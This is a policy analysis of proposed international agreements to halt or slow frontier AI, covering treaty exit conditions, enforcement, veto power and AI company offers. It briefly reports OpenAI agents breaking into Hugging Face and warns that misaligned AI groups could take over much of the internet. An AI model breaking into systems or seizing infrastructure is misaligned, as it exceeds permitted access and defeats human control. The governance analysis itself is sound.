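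A long halt also has more time to fail. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 77% chance of lasting five years but only a 36% chance of lasting 20. Critics of a long halt, some of whom have seen such agreements collapse in war games, worry that a country might pull out once many more states could build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

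Past treaties partly support both sides. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after 30 years and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after about 31. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and no member has withdrawn. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it. A treaty can therefore last for decades without stopping a determined member from violating it. One secret biological weapons programme did not end the world, but MIRI researchers think one secret superintelligence would.

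Several other plans set no time limit because their restrictions depend on risk. Under the framework convention, the ban on tier four lasts until better safeguards exist, whether that takes two years or 50. Aguirre's position is less definite. Finke cites him for the view that people should never build certain levels of AI, but Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* says the choice not to replace humanity with machines holds "at least for a while".

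A middle course is to slow development without stopping it. In July 2026, six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on AI 2027, proposed taking "maybe a decade or so" to reach superintelligence, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They would slow AI research, make companies more open, and spread power among more companies and countries.

### Could AI shorten the wait?

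The main argument for a short pause is that AI could do the alignment research. OpenAI set up a team to pursue this and later disbanded it, and Anthropic has a team working on it. Supporters point out that researchers need computing power, money and capable models as well as time. On this view, developers should build the most capable AI they can reliably control and use it for safety research.

How much time this would save depends on how much AI speeds up the research. Suppose alignment would take people 20 years without AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI speeds up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The same speedup in alignment research would cut the 20 years to about 12. Finishing in five years would require a fourfold speedup, and finishing within the United States' estimated six-month lead would require a 40-fold speedup.

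Scher and colleagues think the approach might work if companies were much more cautious than they are, but object that no company has published a detailed plan for it. They doubt that the first AI systems able to help would be good enough or aligned, and point out that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Misaligned AI might still do useful work under safeguards, but they doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of that.

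Irving's view falls between these two. He thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but that the companies lack compelling evidence that their methods will still work once AI passes human level. This supports testing the methods further, but it is a poor basis for setting the length of a pause in advance on the assumption that they will succeed.

### Does MIRI's halt have an exit?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would need to agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. States would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI, and a development project that the world could monitor. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. AI might speed up the research, but the record would still take several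 years to build.

The commentary suggests these, but none of the draft's articles requires them. Supporters of a controlled build-up therefore object that the halt has no plan for ending. The halt's defenders reply that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules once developers can make a credible case for safety, and that people who know more by then should choose the test.

Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council would have to hold a conference every three years to review how the agreement was working, and other members could recommend changes. But only the council, which MIRI says may never grow beyond the United States and China, could amend the agreement. Because the council would act by consensus, either country could keep the restrictions in place after the other thought them unnecessary.

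This establishes who decides, but not what evidence would persuade them. It also leaves the critics' main point unanswered, because the halt would restrict some of the experiments on stronger models that could produce that evidence. Defenders can reply that the council could approve particular safety experiments when researchers showed they needed more computing power. If the council did this often, the halt would begin to resemble the controlled build-up that its critics want.

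### Finke's five-year term

In a 2026 workshop paper, Finke tries to design an ending in more detail. He assumes a compute limit like MIRI's, an agreement among China and the NATO countries, and no way for members to switch off one another's chips. A "relaxation condition" would raise the limit, probably in several steps, and a "termination condition" would end the agreement.

He found little to copy, because none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies a test for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early. This is understandable for biological weapons, which nobody plans to reintroduce once they are safe, but most proposals to limit AI are meant to end once they have succeeded.

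Finke therefore rates the possible conditions against four criteria. He gives the most weight to accuracy, which means that the condition is met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies do everything they can to meet it sooner. He gives less weight to sovereignty, which is states' freedom to change their minds, and to verifiability, which means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. He gives the least weight to precedent.

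| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
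| Conditions that members set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope, is the most accurate condition but hard to turn into a test. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the system was opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government relying on the closed test would have judged the system much safer than it was.

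Simpler conditions are easier to manipulate. If the limit could rise only after a period without AI incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limit in place could cause an incident. If a global project had to exist first, any country essential to the project could block the rise by refusing to join.

Finke recommends putting the restrictions in force for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them, because nobody yet knows what the right conditions are. He takes this approach from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study the damage to the ozone layer. They adopted binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI is developing faster, he would impose the limits at the start and postpone only the conditions. The members would have to agree on these, and they would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic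 harm to society.

Finke would also let a member leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could resume development in time to stay ahead. MIRI's draft instead requires 12 months' notice, to make sure that a country that leaves cannot resume development. If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would not recommend a right to withdraw.

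The five-year term has two weaknesses. Finke accepts that companies confident of a fixed end date could spend the five years preparing to expand as soon as the term ended. And if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same amount of compute would achieve 243 times as much by the end of the term, so even a small increase in the limit could suddenly allow much more capable AI.

The other weakness is that the limits would presumably lapse if members could not agree. Members could extend the agreement by two years or end it, but a state that expected to win the race could refuse both the conditions and the extension. Under MIRI's draft, a similar deadlock would leave the halt in place. Which approach a reader prefers depends on whether they are more afraid of superintelligence arriving too early or of restrictions that outlast their purpose.

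## Who backs the authority

An international authority needs states to found it, money, territory, chips and staff, intelligence about hidden projects, and force. Someone has to keep it supplied for as long as its restrictions last. In the audit below, a support counts as specified if the plan settles who would provide it, assumed if the plan relies on it but leaves the provider open or gives only an example, and absent if the plan makes no provision for it.

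### Six supports in eight plans

The next table quotes Hausenloy and colleagues on MAGIC, Forethought on the joint AGI project, and Scher and colleagues on the US–China coalition.

| Support | MAGIC | Joint AGI project | US–China coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding states | Assumed: "powerful states like the U.S. and China" | Specified: the "Five Eyes countries" and four others | Specified: "the U.S. and PRC lead a coalition" |
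| Money | Assumed: "collectively supported by member states" | Specified: founders "invest in proportion to their equity" | Specified: council members share the regular budget |
| Host territory | Assumed: "a country like Singapore" | Specified: half the compute "on US territory" | Specified: members' own "monitored facilities" |
| Chips and staff | Assumed: "exclusive resource access" and "the world's leading AI experts" | Specified: "one or more companies" under contract | Specified: owners keep their chips; American and Chinese inspectors |
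| Intelligence | Assumed: "mutual verification" | Assumed: outsiders must "verifiably" stay below the limit | Specified: members' "intelligence agencies" |
| Force | Absent: export controls only | Absent: offenders "cut out of any AI-related trade" | Specified: "Disrupt ASI development if needed" |

The US–China coalition has a provider for all six, largely because the two governments and their companies would keep most of what they already have. But a named backer may still be unwilling. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections could expose sensitive information. The United States would bear much of this burden.

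The other five plans leave more open.

| Body | Founding states | Money and territory | Chips and staff | Intelligence | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Commission and GUARD | Assumed: "some countries" | Assumed: from members | Assumed: from members | Specified: the commission, and members watching one another | Absent |
| Chip agency | Specified: the US, China and other chip-making countries | Territory specified: data centres stay where they are; money assumed | Specified: companies keep their chips and sellers license them | Specified: the chips report their own use | Absent |
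| IOCCR | Assumed: European pressure brings in the US and China | Territory partly specified: existing data centres, later remote sites; money assumed | Chips specified: in its custody; staff assumed | Specified: its own chip tracking, and states | Specified: individual states, with missiles if necessary |
| Network of safety institutes | Assumed: the US and China both join | Specified: national institutes, in their own countries | Specified: the institutes' own testers | Specified: customs and financial records, then remote sensing | Absent: states "should ensure" that a developer stops |
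| Framework convention's council and agency | Assumed: a core group | Left for later agreements | Left for later agreements | Assumed: the agency | Absent |

None of the eight plans gives the authority its own soldiers. This is normal for an international body, but it means that the two plans that include the use of force depend on some government choosing to fight.

### Gaps the authors admit and gaps they miss

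Hausenloy and colleagues say they leave out whether states would agree to MAGIC and what those states would forbid at home. Their disclaimer does not cover who would pay for the laboratory, sell it chips or employ the "security patrols" around it. The paper lists "funding" among the attractions that would bring in the best researchers, which seems to assume that the money is already available.

The paper is also inconsistent about who the founders would be. In the section on membership, the United States and China might champion the project, but in the conclusion, the process begins with national bans in the United States and "a small group of other nations". It is therefore unclear whether China would be a founder or an outsider that the founders would have to stop.

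MacAskill plans for the possibility that the United States seizes the joint project, but seems not to notice that the draft treaty gives nobody the job of inspecting data centres in countries outside the project. Without inspections, those countries can't "verifiably" stay below the training limit.

Force appears in MacAskill's plan only before the project exists. He lists threats of cyberattacks, "kinetic strikes on data centers, or even war" among the ways to press the United States to share control. Once the founders had signed, the project would not have that force to use against anyone else.

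Other authors acknowledge the main gap in their plans, which is political will for Scher and colleagues, a way to make a nuclear power comply for Miotti, and the institutions that Cass-Beggs and colleagues postpone. Governments can see from these admissions what they still have to negotiate. A gap that authors miss is worse, because the rest of the plan may depend on it.

### What AI companies have offered

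Governments own few of the chips these plans need. Five companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and private companies employ most of the people who know how to train frontier models. An authority would have to persuade or compel these companies to cooperate, so what their leaders offered in September 2026 is useful evidence.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AI systems might do, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

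Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote only that "Dario [Amodei] is right", and Hassabis said the details needed work. Of the five companies with most of the compute, only Google had a leader among these four CEOs.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first. Under that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops.

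In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei said some of this would need government support and asked for an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or legislation before working on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under such a waiver.

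The third step is an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. States could most easily ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to limit how fast AI improves itself. He ranked a full slowdown or pause, the main aim of MIRI's draft, as the hardest.

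Amodei also argued that if democracies slowed down alone by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. Scher and colleagues put that lead at about six months, while Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment work. If their estimate is right, the companies can gain that much time only if China slows down too. Yet he would keep American export controls on chips, so he would be asking China to slow down without letting it buy the chips that MIRI's draft would normally allow.

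The American government did not take up the offer. Two days later, President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). At the end of the month, the White House and leading companies agreed on a voluntary accord that includes internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells most of the chips, had already argued for running "as fast as you can" (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*).

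On 30 November Anthropic went a little further and promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

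The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that AI would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add at most 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days per generation would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the year or more that Amodei wanted, but Anthropic has not imposed that delay on itself.

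These offers have some value to an authority because evaluators who already work inside the companies could become its inspectors, and they would know far more than a satellite can show. But a company that lets them in voluntarily can also send them away. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

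The offers also fall well short of what the plans need. Amodei's three steps do not include handing over chips, lending staff to a joint laboratory or obeying an international order to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". MIRI's coalition would have to compel Anthropic, and only the American government could readily do that.

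### When a founder breaks the rules

Suppose the United States helps to found the authority and then secretly uses a military base to train a model far above the limit. An engineer at the base tells the British government. The United States, unlike the owner of the hidden site discussed earlier, helps to run the authority that should stop the training.

| Body | What it would need from the United States | What others could do without it |
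|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Cooperation from the American companies that design most AI chips; probably money | Stop selling it chips and chip-making machines |
| Joint AGI project | Votes for any penalty; more than half the money; half the data centres | Stop selling it chip-making machines; shut down the project's own data centres |
| International AI Safety Commission | Enforcement of American law against the American government | Impose sanctions separately |
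| US–China coalition | A vote for any joint finding; its share of the budget | Sabotage or attack the base |
| Chip agency | A refusal by the American chip seller to license the base | Withhold signatures, if the licences need several governments |
| IOCCR | Custody of the chips on the base | Switch off American work at shared sites; attack the base |
| Network of safety institutes | Tests by the American institute and an order from its government | No response set out |
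| Framework convention's council and agency | Permission to inspect; possibly a vote | Impose a penalty, if the council can agree on one |

MAGIC's only penalty is cutting off chip supplies. Enforcing it against the United States would depend mainly on Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce them. Taiwan would have to punish the country it relies on for weapons. The penalty also would not take away the chips the base already had.

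The joint AGI project's kill switches and divided weights would not stop this breach, because they protect only the project's own data centres and models, and the secret model is on a military base. If the allies used the switches in protest, they would stop the lawful project and leave the secret one running. They would also be confronting the United States, whose forces most of the other eight founders depend on for their defence.

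Under MIRI's draft, the United States could block a finding against itself. The technical body must share everything with both founders, the United States and China, so if Britain gave it the engineer's report, Washington might hear of it as soon as Beijing did and move the chips. China could still act alone, without American votes, money or soldiers. This plan therefore deals with the case more completely than the others, but it does so through a Chinese attack on an American military base, or an American attack on a Chinese one if China were the offender.

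The power of Aguirre's chip agency depends on who holds the licensing keys. In the basic version, Nvidia would have to refuse its own government a licence. If each licence needed signatures from five of seven governors, any three could block it, and the United States could not override them. About 30% of the IOCCR's members could also use the off-switches without an American vote. But neither licences nor off-switches would work on unlicensed chips that the army had kept back.

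The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the simplest difficulty. The government that "should ensure" that the developer stops would be the developer.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

In 1946 the United States proposed that no country be able to veto punishment for breaking international rules on atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the country on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would be certain to face punishment. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally block such a penalty, but Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

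The Soviet Union objected that the great powers had joined the UN on the basis of the veto. Without it, a majority that usually sided with the United States could find the Soviet Union guilty and punish it. The order of the steps also favoured the Americans, who would keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its mines and factories to foreigners and gave up its chance to catch up. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and that the veto remain.

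On 30 December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan's failure shows that a great power may refuse to join a body in which its rivals can vote to punish it. But the veto clause may not have been the only reason the plan failed. Stalin was already building a bomb, and he might have rejected the inspections and the American head start even if he had kept his veto. The clause also might not have worked. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier American draft, thought the promise of punishment added nothing and would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. A majority vote would not have created an army able to punish the United States or the Soviet Union without a war.

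Under MIRI's draft, the founders keep their vetoes, so neither could condemn the other, and both would stop at the same time. This meets two of the Soviet objections to Baruch's plan and makes the body easier to join, but it also removes the power that Baruch thought essential. The IAEA's history suggests that an institution can work on these terms, because it refers serious breaches to the Security Council, where five states hold vetoes. But the IAEA has never had to take nuclear weapons away from those five states, which is the case most relevant here.

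Two other plans come closer to repeating the problem of 1946. In the joint AGI project, only the United States could be sure of blocking a penalty, so if China joined later, it would be in roughly the Soviet Union's position, open to punishment by a rival that kept its lead. The IOCCR goes further than the Baruch Plan because a founder would have to fear a hostile minority as well as a hostile majority.

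### Is the authority more than its founders' agreement?

One view is that an authority run by great powers is no more than an agreement between them. The breach case largely supports this, as does the wording of MIRI's paper, in which decision-making power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". The United States and China can maintain the halt with inspectors and a telephone line as long as both want it, but if either stops wanting it, the technical body cannot hold that country to it. On this view, the exit depends on the two governments, however the treaty describes the body.

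The other view is that a common body still changes what its founders know, how fast they can act and how hard it is for them to leave. Facts from a shared source are useful to governments that trust neither Washington nor Beijing. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a system excluding much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. A body with many members could help with both. But shared facts do not bind a great power. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The finding was correct, but the United States still invaded that month.

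A clearer benefit of an international authority is speed. Without a common official, two governments would have to negotiate before tightening a training limit. MIRI's draft would let the Director-General tighten it temporarily in an emergency, and the governments would then decide whether to keep the change.

A common body can also make leaving riskier by making it visible. When North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, other governments knew immediately that something had changed. They had almost four years to act before its first nuclear test, but they failed to prevent it.

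The value of better detection depends on how long a breach takes. If rival intelligence services had a 5% chance each month of finding a secret project, the project would have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of staying hidden for a year. If inspectors and protected whistleblowers raised the monthly chance of detection to 15%, the chance of staying hidden would fall to 14%. For a 12-day training run, the same improvement would lower the chance of finishing undetected only from about 98% to 94%.

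The first view is therefore right about who controls the exit, but a common body could do more against a breach that takes months than that view suggests. Building superintelligence in secret would probably take many experiments and training runs, which would give inspectors more chances to detect it than a single run would. The inspectors could warn the other founder in time, but that founder would still have to decide whether to act.
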